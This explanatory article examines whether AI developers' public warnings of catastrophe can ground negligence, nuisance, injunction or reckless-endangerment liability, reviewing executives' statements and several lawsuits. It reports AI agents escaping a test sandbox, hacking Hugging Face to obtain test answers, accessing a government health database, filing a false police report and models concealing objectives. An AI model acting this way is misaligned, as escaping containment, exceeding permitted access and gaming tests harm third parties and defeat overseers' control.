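# Using AI developers' warnings of existential danger as grounds for legal liability

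## What AI developers have said about the danger, and the legal terms involved

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Several of their leaders have said publicly that AI could kill very large numbers of people, or everyone, and their companies still build it. Lawyers, legal scholars and campaigners disagree about whether such statements can help make the companies liable, either now, because of the danger described, or later, once someone has been hurt.

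To many people, an AI developer's warning of catastrophe sounds like an admission of guilt. Journalists raised the issue long before it reached a court. When hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a warning about extinction in May 2023, Goudarzi (2023) asked why anyone would release and keep improving a technology that frightened its own makers, and pointed out that AI is not a natural disaster like a tsunami. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that there was a one-in-ten chance the next generation of planes would end in catastrophe.

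AI companies justify continuing their work by arguing that a developer that slows down alone falls behind the others. They also argue that careful people should be the ones doing the work, and Anthropic's founders told investors that they started the company "in large part to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". Sceptics doubt that the fear is sincere. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said in 2023 that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract people from data theft and wasted energy. In 2026 critics accused Anthropic and OpenAI of hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt and said that executives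 sound calmer in the press than they do in private.

### The statements and their settings

Here, a "statement of danger" is a statement by a developer or executive that their technology could cause catastrophe or extinction. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes many of the examples below. Four nonprofit groups filed the complaint in California in November 2026 against the five companies named above. The speaker's position at the time matters because some of the most quoted remarks predate the companies they are now used against.

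| Date | Speaker and setting | Post at the time | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Elon Musk, taking questions at a conference | Ran SpaceX, then a rocket company | AI in general |
| February 2015 | Sam Altman, blog post | Ran Y Combinator; OpenAI did not exist | Future superhuman AI |
| June 2015 | Altman, on-stage interview | The same | AI in general |
| April 2023 | Musk, television interview | Ran SpaceX; had just incorporated X.AI | AI in general |
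| May 2023 | Joint statement on extinction | Signatories ran OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | AI in general |
| April 2025 | Google DeepMind research paper | Research staff, including a co-founder | Future AI |
| September 2025 | Dario Amodei, on-stage interview | Ran Anthropic | The future of AI in general |
| August 2026 | Anthropic, risk report | The company itself | Its own models |
| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger, post on X | Led a research team at Anthropic | AI in general, and Anthropic's lack of a plan |
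| September 2026 | Altman, post on X | Ran OpenAI | AI in general |
| October 2026 | Anthropic, share prospectus | The company itself | AI in general, and its own models |

Musk said "we are summoning the demon" in a question-and-answer session at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October 2014. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he guessed that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, meaning a threat to its survival, and was inclined to think that regulators should have some oversight.

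Altman's two remarks of 2015 are blunter. In a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. That June, in an on-stage interview at an Airbnb conference, he said, "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world," adding that there would be great companies in the meantime. Business Insider's *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm* included this in a selection of his remarks from the event. It reads like a joke, at least in part, but Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, noted that Altman said in the same interview that as president he would commit perhaps $100 billion to research on AI safety.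 Altman was then head of Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups. He and Musk became co-chairs of OpenAI when it was announced that December, as the essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) records, so neither remark was a statement by OpenAI.

Musk had incorporated X.AI the month before he spoke to the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in April 2023, and he used the interview to announce a rival to existing chatbots, Duffy and Maruf reported in *Elon Musk warns AI could cause ‘civilization destruction’*. The plaintiffs quote only his phrase "civilization destruction". Musk's fuller statement was that AI had the potential for it, "however small one may regard that probability", and that the probability was "non-trivial". *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023) reports that he repeated the warning to US senators that September.

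The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, is a single sentence saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability and does not mention any company's products. It is useful to a plaintiff because of who signed it. The signatories included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and chief technology officer, Anthropic's president, Microsoft's chief technology officer and two co-founders of xAI, Musk's AI company. The Center, a nonprofit, confirmed signatories by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. An announcement on the day of the statement's release, *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*,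 noted that Meta's executives had not signed. Plaintiffs therefore have less to quote from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, though he has written of "safety concerns" and of making sure that humanity keeps control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out a research plan for preventing "severe harm" from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as a system that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They left the threshold for severe harm open, but gave risks that "permanently destroy humanity" as a clear example. They used the phrase to illustrate a definition, not to make a forecast. The plaintiffs nevertheless had some basis for connecting AGI with such harm, because Shah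 and colleagues also wrote that they expected AGI to pose a potential risk of severe harm and found it plausible that powerful systems would arrive by 2030. They added that developers could argue that the models of early 2025 were unable to cause severe harm even if they tried, though that argument might soon stop applying.

Amodei gave his estimate of 25% on 17 September 2025, at a conference in Washington, after an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said that he hated the term. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". The question was about the destruction of humanity, but his answer was vaguer and covered the whole future of AI, whoever builds it. The plaintiffs add that, according to Amodei, the threat includes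 a large-scale biological attack, citing a news report from July 2023, two years before he gave the estimate.

He was later more specific. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote of a serious risk of a major biological attack "with casualties potentially in the millions or more". He also named AI companies as another source of danger, which he admitted was awkward for the head of one to say. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) published long extracts from the essay.

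OpenAI's leaders gave several warnings in quick succession in September 2026. Altman said on the 3rd that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody", according to The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI*. Days later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described new dangers from accelerating AI progress and called for companies to slow down voluntarily. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, noted that the timing was awkward because OpenAI had just published an account of using AI to speed up its own research. Scribner (2026), in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, reported that Altman then wrote on X that AI progress could "go very badly" if humans lose control of AI or if one person, company or country gains enormous power from it.

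The starkest warning that month came from below the executive level. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, endorsed Coxon's warning and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within a decade. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend) for superintelligence, and was "not clearly on track to". Unlike nearly everything the chief executives have said, that last remark is about his own employer's preparations. Axios observed that inside a laboratory, a figure such as 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas people outside hear it as a safety alarm.

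Anthropic's formal assessments of its own models have used much milder language. In August 2026, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations, but only from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

US law requires a company selling shares to the public to list what might go wrong, and Anthropic spent more than 90 pages doing so in the prospectus, known as an S-1, that it published on 26 October 2026. In its best-known sentence, Anthropic warned that advanced AI systems generally, without enough safeguards and oversight, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse them or let them act with a high degree of autonomy (see Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms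 from runaway AI*). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also told investors that its own models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that misaligned behaviour inside the company could lead to models operating outside its intended controls. The analyst Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought that it understated the danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he complained that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice.

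The most frightening statements are mostly about AI in general or systems that nobody has built yet, while statements about a company's existing models are mostly narrower. How a court should treat this difference depends on what the plaintiff has to prove.

### Negligence, strict liability and crime

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue, usually for money. The plaintiff generally must show that the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case the state prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can ask for a fine or a prison sentence.

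Suppose that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breaks into a hospital's computers and a patient dies as a result. If the family sues the developer for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, it has to establish four elements:

- **Duty.** The law required the developer to take care to avoid harming people in the patient's position. This often turns on foreseeability: whether a reasonable person in the developer's place would have expected this kind of harm.
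- **Breach.** The developer did less than a reasonably careful developer would have done. It might have skipped a safety test that its competitors ran.
- **Causation.** The patient would have lived if the developer had taken proper care, and the link between the carelessness and the death is not too remote. A criminal who misused the agent, or a hospital that ignored a security update, can make this hard to show.
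- **Harm.** Somebody suffered an injury or loss of a kind that the law compensates. Exposure to a risk is usually not enough.

Strict liability removes breach from that list. The family would still have to prove that the developer's activity caused the death, but the developer could not escape liability by showing that it had been careful. Courts have long applied this rule to a few activities, such as blasting with explosives, that stay dangerous however much care people take. Product liability, which covers defective products and inadequate warnings about them, mixes the two approaches. American courts apply strict liability to some defects and something close to a negligence test to others.

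Criminal recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, whereas a person can be negligent without ever having thought of the danger. A prosecutor might therefore be interested in an executive's public estimate of catastrophe as evidence that the executive was aware of the risk, although such an estimate does not settle whether the risk was unjustifiable.

### Damages and injunctions

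Damages are money that a court orders a defendant to pay for harm that has occurred. They normally match the victim's loss, and in serious cases a court can add punitive damages to punish and deter. The threat of paying damages is meant to make companies careful, but it weakens when a company is "judgment-proof", meaning here that the possible harm exceeds everything it owns. Nobody would be left to sue after an extinction, and Anthropic has warned investors that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

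An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A plaintiff can ask for one before any harm occurs, so it appeals to people who fear a catastrophe that no payment could repair. The plaintiff must have standing, meaning a personal injury or stake that the court can remedy, which is hard to show when the danger threatens everybody equally.

Five positions on the liability of frontier developers draw on these ideas:

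- Developers' own warnings justify a court order against them now, before a catastrophe.
- Building AI this dangerous is already a crime under existing law.
- Ordinary negligence and product liability law can deal with the harm that AI causes.
- Developers should pay for the harm their systems cause, however careful they were.
- Legislatures should limit developers' liability and leave safety to regulators.

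## The view that developers' own warnings justify a court order now

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups filed a complaint in San Francisco that collects many of the executives' warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI asked the court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, and SpaceX's AI companies from building systems more capable than those they already had. The groups argue that a judge already has grounds to intervene if a company says its technology could kill everyone and cannot show that it controls that technology. Florida's attorney general had made a similar argument in September, against OpenAI alone.

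### The argument for a freeze

Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint for the groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Much of the complaint relies on statements by the companies' leaders, including Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world and Amodei's 25% figure. It also quotes an October 2016 magazine profile in which Altman said he prepared for survival partly in case AI attacked people. He was co-chair of OpenAI by then, so the company will find this statement harder to dismiss than the 2015 remark.

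Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other groups also vouch for the warnings themselves, writing that the companies are "not wrong" and that science and independent experts support what the executives have said. This gives the groups an answer if the companies say that the estimates were guesses or that the speaker was joking. At a trial, the groups would presumably call such experts to prove the danger, and use the executives' words to prove that the companies knew about it.

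The groups argue that AI differs from other dangerous but lawful businesses because its makers do not understand it well enough to control it. They describe the most advanced models as "black boxes" and write that the companies know of no reliable way to prevent them from causing harm. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, a newsletter analysis of the complaint, Hetzscholdt (2026) accepted that developers cannot fully explain their models but thought that the groups had confused this with being unable to manage the risk. Nobody can predict exactly how an aircraft or a medicine will behave either, and people still use them because somebody assesses and manages the risk.

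That comparison also helps the groups' case, because regulators have to approve a new airliner or drug before anyone can sell it, whereas Congress has so far declined to regulate AI. The groups write that no other industry may treat its unsafe products as inevitable, "much less ones that could kill us all". Swenson (2026) noted in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that President Trump had encouraged the companies to police themselves. The groups see a judge as the remaining option if neither Congress nor the president will act.

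The groups also point to harm that has already begun. Their complaint opens with the escape of hundreds of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, then lists four smaller incidents taken from news reports. OpenAI agents tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico and gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. An Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false report, and another got past a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia. All five incidents involved OpenAI or Anthropic, so they are weak evidence that Google, Meta or SpaceX has lost control of its AI systems.

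The groups want courts to act before something worse happens, because they expect the companies' systems only to become more capable. The companies themselves say that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The groups fear that it would then become far more powerful than people and impossible to control, so they argue that a court that waited for proof would act too late to prevent this.

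### Unfair competition and public nuisance

To turn this into a legal claim, the groups must name a law that the companies have broken. They use California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Despite the law's name, the person suing does not have to be a competitor.

"Unlawful" is the most useful of the three words. If a plaintiff shows that a business broke some other law, the Unfair Competition Law treats the breach as a separate wrong. California's courts call this "borrowing". The other law does not have to let private citizens sue. In 1998 the California Supreme Court allowed a company called Stop Youth Addiction to sue a supermarket chain over cigarette sales to minors, although private parties had no right to enforce the criminal law against such sales.

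A practice can be "unfair" even if it breaks no other law. Courts have disagreed about how to test for unfairness, but one common approach is to weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness. The nonprofits also rely on the word "unfair", according to Hetzscholdt, and under that test the companies would have a reason to list everything AI is good for.

The law covers a wide range of conduct but offers private plaintiffs few remedies. They can win an injunction or the return of money the business wrongly took, but not damages. An injunction suits plaintiffs who want to stop something, and the statute lets a court restrain anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition as well as anyone already doing it. Private plaintiffs must also have lost money or property of their own. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work, and the court has not yet decided whether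 that is enough.

Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems;
- developing AGI or superintelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack into other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

Hacking fits the borrowing method most easily, because California already punishes people who break into computers. The companies would reply that nobody told the agents to hack anything. An existing rule against developing AGI is much harder to find, so the groups rely on a broader wrong called public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares.

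Under California's Civil Code, a nuisance can be anything that harms health or obstructs the free use of property, and it is public when it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The nonprofits' allegations follow this wording closely. Swenson reported that the nonprofits accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems.

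Public nuisance claims traditionally concerned things like blocked roads and foul-smelling factories. More recently, state and local governments have brought them against manufacturers, with mixed results. In 2017 a California appeal court largely upheld an order that made three companies pay to deal with lead paint in older homes. The governments had to prove that the companies had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing it was hazardous, and much of the case concerned what the companies' predecessors had known decades earlier. Proving knowledge should be far easier against an AI executive who has warned of the danger in public. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, because it would not extend public nuisance to the making and selling of lawful products.

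In both of those cases people had already suffered the harm, whereas the nonprofits mainly want protection from systems that nobody has finished building. According to Hetzscholdt, they want the judge to bar the five companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their most advanced systems of 12 November 2026. They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research towards more capable AI. The existing versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could apparently stay on sale.

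Such an order would be hard to enforce. A company's next model might write better software than the last one but be worse at biology, or it might be no smarter but cost a tenth as much to run, so that ten times as many copies could work at once. Someone would have to tell the judge whether such a model counts as more capable. The ban on AI-run research raises a similar difficulty at companies where AI already writes much of the code, because it depends on how much a human has to do for the research not to count as AI-run. Hetzscholdt thought the evidence of danger was much stronger than the case for this order, because showing that a technology is risky does not establish that the law lets a court suspend it.

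### The attack on Hugging Face

The best available evidence for a loss of control comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet. Many copies of the models were running at once as agents. They found ways to communicate with one another despite restrictions, and then found a way out to the internet.

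From there they attacked Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that they got into its servers with stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it days later.

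Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test that OpenAI had set them. The agents reached five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no effect on the other models, datasets and applications that its customers use. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. In a fuller report on 26 August, it acknowledged that the agents had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure.

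For the nonprofits, the incident makes up for the vagueness of most of the executives' statements. It involved real models and an identifiable company as the victim, and the developer did not dispute what had happened. It also matches two of the five practices on the list, hacking and escape. However, it is weak evidence about extinction, because the damage was small and breaking into a website to cheat on a test is far from killing anyone. It does show that a leading developer could lose control of hundreds of agents for days without knowing, which makes the same developer's assurances about more capable agents harder to trust.

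California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the same events on 16 November, four days after the nonprofits, and he too relied on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. But in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, his lawyers dismiss what they call "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI. They call the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, they say, OpenAI knew that its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. They allege that OpenAI strips its experimental models of the safeguards it builds into released ones, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

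The two complaints therefore lead to different orders. If nobody knows how to contain these systems, as the nonprofits believe, only a freeze is enough. If OpenAI was careless, it can continue once it has built a better sandbox and monitors it properly. Bonta's request is closer to the second. He wants the court to make OpenAI end the practices he calls unlawful and remove the danger to the public. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation and the surrender of any profits the company made from the violations.

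OpenAI's warnings play a smaller and more conventional part in Bonta's case. His lawyers point out that the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which helps to show that it could have foreseen this one. They also contrast the warnings with its promises of strict control and constant monitoring, which they say misled the public. The state alleges, for example, that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had told the public about only 27 of those times. This argument would be weaker against a company that had warned of the danger and promised nothing. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified.

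### Florida's attempt to hold OpenAI to its word

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is mostly about ChatGPT's effects on its users. It alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and made children addicted. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the suit has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. Uthmeier had already opened an investigation of the company, which he later widened to possible criminal charges.

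Florida's lawyers use Altman's statements to try to prove that he knew of the danger and went ahead anyway. They quote his line about the end of the world and the great companies that would come first, and comment that "such a cavalier attitude is no joke". They list the guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks that he said he had collected, and conclude that he had planned for his own safety while neglecting everyone else's. They also quote his February 2015 blog post about an AI that "wipes us out" and present it as a warning about "his project", although OpenAI did not yet exist.

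The more damaging passages compare what OpenAI said with what it did. Florida's lawyers allege that Altman pledged a fifth of OpenAI's computing power to a team working on AI that might turn against people, a problem the company itself said could lead to human extinction. They say the team got one or two per cent, mostly on the oldest machines, before OpenAI dissolved it. Their source is a magazine investigation, so they would still have to prove this in court. If they can, it will be better evidence than a remark at a conference, because it concerns a specific precaution that OpenAI thought necessary and then did not take. But fear of a superhuman AI does not show that Altman knew a chatbot might encourage a suicidal teenager, which is closer to the harm Florida is suing over.

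On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction, which would apply while Florida's case continues. It would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked the judge to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and to stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to hold people's attention. Besides the Hugging Face attack, the state's lawyers cited an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempts to hack US government websites, and a news report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Most of the incidents examined so far were not known to have caused real-world harm.

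A judge would normally consider whether Florida is likely to win, whether the harm would be irreparable, and whether the order is in the public interest. Florida's lawyers added an unusual argument, that the defendants had publicly endorsed the restraint themselves: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." This alludes to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could listen to the Sirens without steering his ship onto the rocks. The lawyers' argument is that OpenAI knows competition will tempt it to go too fast and has asked for someone to hold it back. Uthmeier said in a video that if Altman had meant what he said about slowing down, he could join the state's request.

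The argument is clever, but it stretches what OpenAI's leaders had said. Earlier that month, the company's chief scientist had called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily, which is different from asking a Florida court to restrain one company while the others continue. Pusateri relied on this difference when he replied that OpenAI would work with Florida and other states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

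The nonprofits' suit partly avoids this objection by naming five companies at once. It might even help the companies, because slowing down under a court order is legally safer than agreeing among themselves to slow down. Bot Mutiny reported that a separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company of making an illegal agreement to slow AI development.

OpenAI had already stopped some of its work when Florida asked for the order. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November, dates its pause in training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Walker and Lotz reported on the day of the motion that OpenAI had recently announced the pause, though some coverage placed it after Florida's filing. Florida can argue that the pause shows stopping is possible, and that OpenAI should not decide when it is safe to start again.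 OpenAI can argue that it stopped without an order and does not need one.

By 13 November the Florida court had not decided the motion. OpenAI has fought to keep that case from a state jury, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. In San Francisco, none of the five companies had filed a response to the nonprofits, and no ruling had been reported.

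## The view that building dangerous AI is already a crime

Some people think AI executives should be prosecuted, because recklessly endangering other people's lives is already a crime in much of the United States, even if nobody gets hurt. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* says that if someone testifies to having made a tool that could end the world, "you'd expect that person to be immediately marched out in handcuffs". The article suggests a charge of making terrorist threats, but that does not really fit, because the executives are warning of something they say they want to prevent. Reckless endangerment fits better, since a person can commit it without wanting to hurt anyone.

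Supporters of this view compare AI development to ordinary cases of endangerment. A driver who flees the police with an unwilling passenger has endangered the passenger, whether or not the car crashes. A builder who uses poor materials in a bridge has endangered the people who cross it, even if the bridge is still standing. Supporters see AI development as another case of shoddy work on something that can kill people. The builder might deny knowing that the steel was weak, but it is harder for AI executives to claim ignorance because they have publicly warned of the danger for years.

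### Reckless endangerment in American law

Criminal law varies by state, but much of it draws on the *Model Penal Code* (1985), a template completed in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. The template has no legal force of its own, but it influenced 34 states that rewrote their criminal law over the next two decades.

Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and if doing so is a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. The Code defines reckless endangerment as recklessly doing something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". Pennsylvania's *§ 2705. Recklessly endangering another person* uses the same words and makes the offence a misdemeanour, a less serious crime.

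The offence is deliberately general. Hawaii, like most states, used to have separate laws against acts such as storing explosives in populated areas and releasing dangerous animals. According to the Hawaii State Legislature, the general offence removed the need for a new law for each dangerous object or act. This helps the case against AI developers because a prosecutor does not need a statute that mentions AI.

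The wording differs between states, however, and the differences matter a good deal for AI.

| State | Offence | What the prosecutor must show |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Reckless endangerment | Conduct that "places or may place" someone in danger of death or serious injury |
| Hawaii | Reckless endangering | Conduct that places someone in such danger; a felony if it involves "widely dangerous means" |
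| New York | First-degree reckless endangerment | A "grave risk of death", created with "depraved indifference to human life" |
| Texas | Deadly conduct | "Imminent danger" of serious injury |
| Florida | Culpable negligence | Exposing someone to injury through extreme carelessness |
| California | No general offence | Only particular crimes, such as reckless driving and child endangerment |

California is the biggest obstacle, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there and the state has no general crime of reckless endangerment. The American Law Institute listed a proposed new criminal code for California among those that failed to pass. A Californian prosecutor would have to fit AI development into a narrower crime, or wait for a death and charge manslaughter. A prosecutor in Pennsylvania could try to charge a Californian company with endangering Pennsylvanians,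 but would first have to persuade a court that enough of the offence had happened in Pennsylvania.

### Applying the offence to a developer

A defendant has to be aware of the risk that his own conduct creates, so general warnings about AI make awareness look easier to prove than it is. Altman was running OpenAI when he said, in a podcast interview according to Gizmodo, that the bad outcome was "lights-out for all of us". But an executive can believe that AI may one day kill everyone and also sincerely believe that the model his company is training will not. Anthropic's August 2026 report, which rated the risk from its own models' misalignment as "low", is consistent with that. An internal memo about a particular model would be more useful to a prosecutor than a remark about AI in general.

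The offence doesn't require that anyone was hurt, but someone must have been in danger. Pennsylvania's courts have held that pointing an unloaded gun at someone is not reckless endangerment, because the gun could not have hurt anyone. Developers could make the same argument about their existing models, which nobody thinks could wipe out humanity. A prosecutor might reply that training the next model is like loading the gun, and that the words "may place" cover this. That reply would be weaker in Hawaii, where the statute reproduced in WomensLaw's *707-714 Reckless endangering in the second degree* omits those words, and weaker still in Texas, where the danger must be imminent.

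Judges are also more comfortable punishing conduct that resembles something that has killed people before. A judge who knows that car chases kill can easily apply the same rule to a van or a boat. Nobody has yet died because a superintelligence escaped human control, so a prosecutor would need a convincing comparison. One possibility is an owner who fails to confine a dangerous pet. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fits this comparison quite well because OpenAI's agents escaped their confinement. However, they broke into computers and put nobody's life at risk.

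The next difficulty is whether the risk is "substantial". Playing Russian roulette on someone else, with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, is plainly reckless, and the chance of death is one in six, or about 17%. Amodei's figure of 25% is higher, and Hubinger's, of more than 10% within a decade, is not far below. The harm is also vastly greater. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, compared with a sixth of a death for one pull of the trigger. Jurors may consider this, because the *Model Penal Code* definition covers the "nature and degree" of the risk, which includes how bad the result would be.

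The comparison with Russian roulette is less convincing as evidence about one company. The odds in Russian roulette can be calculated from the number of chambers, whereas the AI figures are personal judgements about something that has never happened, and other experts put the chance close to zero. The one-in-six chance is also the risk from one person pulling the trigger once, while Amodei and Hubinger were estimating the combined result of what many companies might do over years. The risk added by one company training one model could be much smaller, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate it. Jurors would have to be sure, beyond reasonable doubt, that this defendant had created a substantial risk of the disaster, though not that the disaster would happen.

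Russian roulette also has no useful purpose, so nobody needs to ask whether the risk was justified, but that may be the hardest question about AI. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes an example from the American drafters about a surgeon who performs an operation that will very probably kill the patient. The surgeon is not reckless if he reasonably thinks that the patient has no safer chance. Developers could compare themselves to the surgeon and point to the diseases that AI might cure. However, the surgeon's patient normally agrees to the operation and stands to gain from it, whereas most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill never agreed to the risk.

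In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026), a legal researcher at the University of Antwerp, suggests that the executives have already lost this argument because, by predicting the possible end of the world, they have admitted that the harms outweigh any benefits. That goes too far, since Amodei put the chance of things going very well at 75%, and a person can think a gamble is both terrifying and worth taking. Whether it is worth taking on everyone else's behalf is a moral question. The American template left the jury to decide whether the conduct deserved condemnation, because its drafters accepted that no legal formula could settle that question.

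Developers would also argue that stopping alone lets others take the lead. Altman wrote in 2023 that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could do grievous harm, and that "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead could do that too". If a careful company lowers the overall danger by staying in front, its decision to continue could be justified. But the jury would have to believe that the company is more careful than its rivals and that its progress does not make them hurry. It would not be enough to say that rivals would have continued anyway, just as two people racing cars through a town cannot each escape blame by saying that the other would have raced regardless.

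The template also has a "choice of evils" defence, for people who break the law to prevent something worse. A defendant who recklessly helped to create the emergency cannot use this defence against a charge of recklessness. Prosecutors would argue that the leading AI companies started the race they now say they cannot leave.

That leaves gross deviation, which involves comparing the defendant with a law-abiding person in the same position. If all the leading developers behave similarly, each can point to the others to argue that its conduct is normal. A whole industry can be reckless, but a company is easier to convict if it skipped a precaution that its rivals took or that it had itself called necessary. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI missed signs of earlier escapes is of this kind, and it would help a prosecutor even if nobody at OpenAI had ever mentioned extinction.

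New York's more serious offence is even harder to prove. The New York State Senate's *Reckless endangerment in the first degree* requires "depraved indifference", and the model jury instructions in the New York State Unified Court System's *Reckless Endangerment in the First Degree* also require a "grave and unjustifiable risk" of death. An executive who warns the public, asks for regulation and pays for safety research does not look indifferent to human life, so the warnings might help the defence more than the prosecution.

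### Convicting a company or an executive

A company has no mind of its own, so courts look at the people who work for it. In the federal courts, a company is generally guilty of a crime that an employee commits as part of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. For serious crimes, many states also require that the board or a senior manager took part in the crime or recklessly tolerated it. Under that stricter rule, a chief executive's warnings are especially useful to prosecutors, because a chief executive is senior enough that their knowledge counts as the company's.

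Australian judges have developed a broader approach, in which they can infer a company's state of mind from its systems, policies and practices. Krook argues that under this approach an AI company with a poor safety culture and no proper testing could count as reckless, even if no individual there was reckless. He accepts that other countries would need to change their law first.

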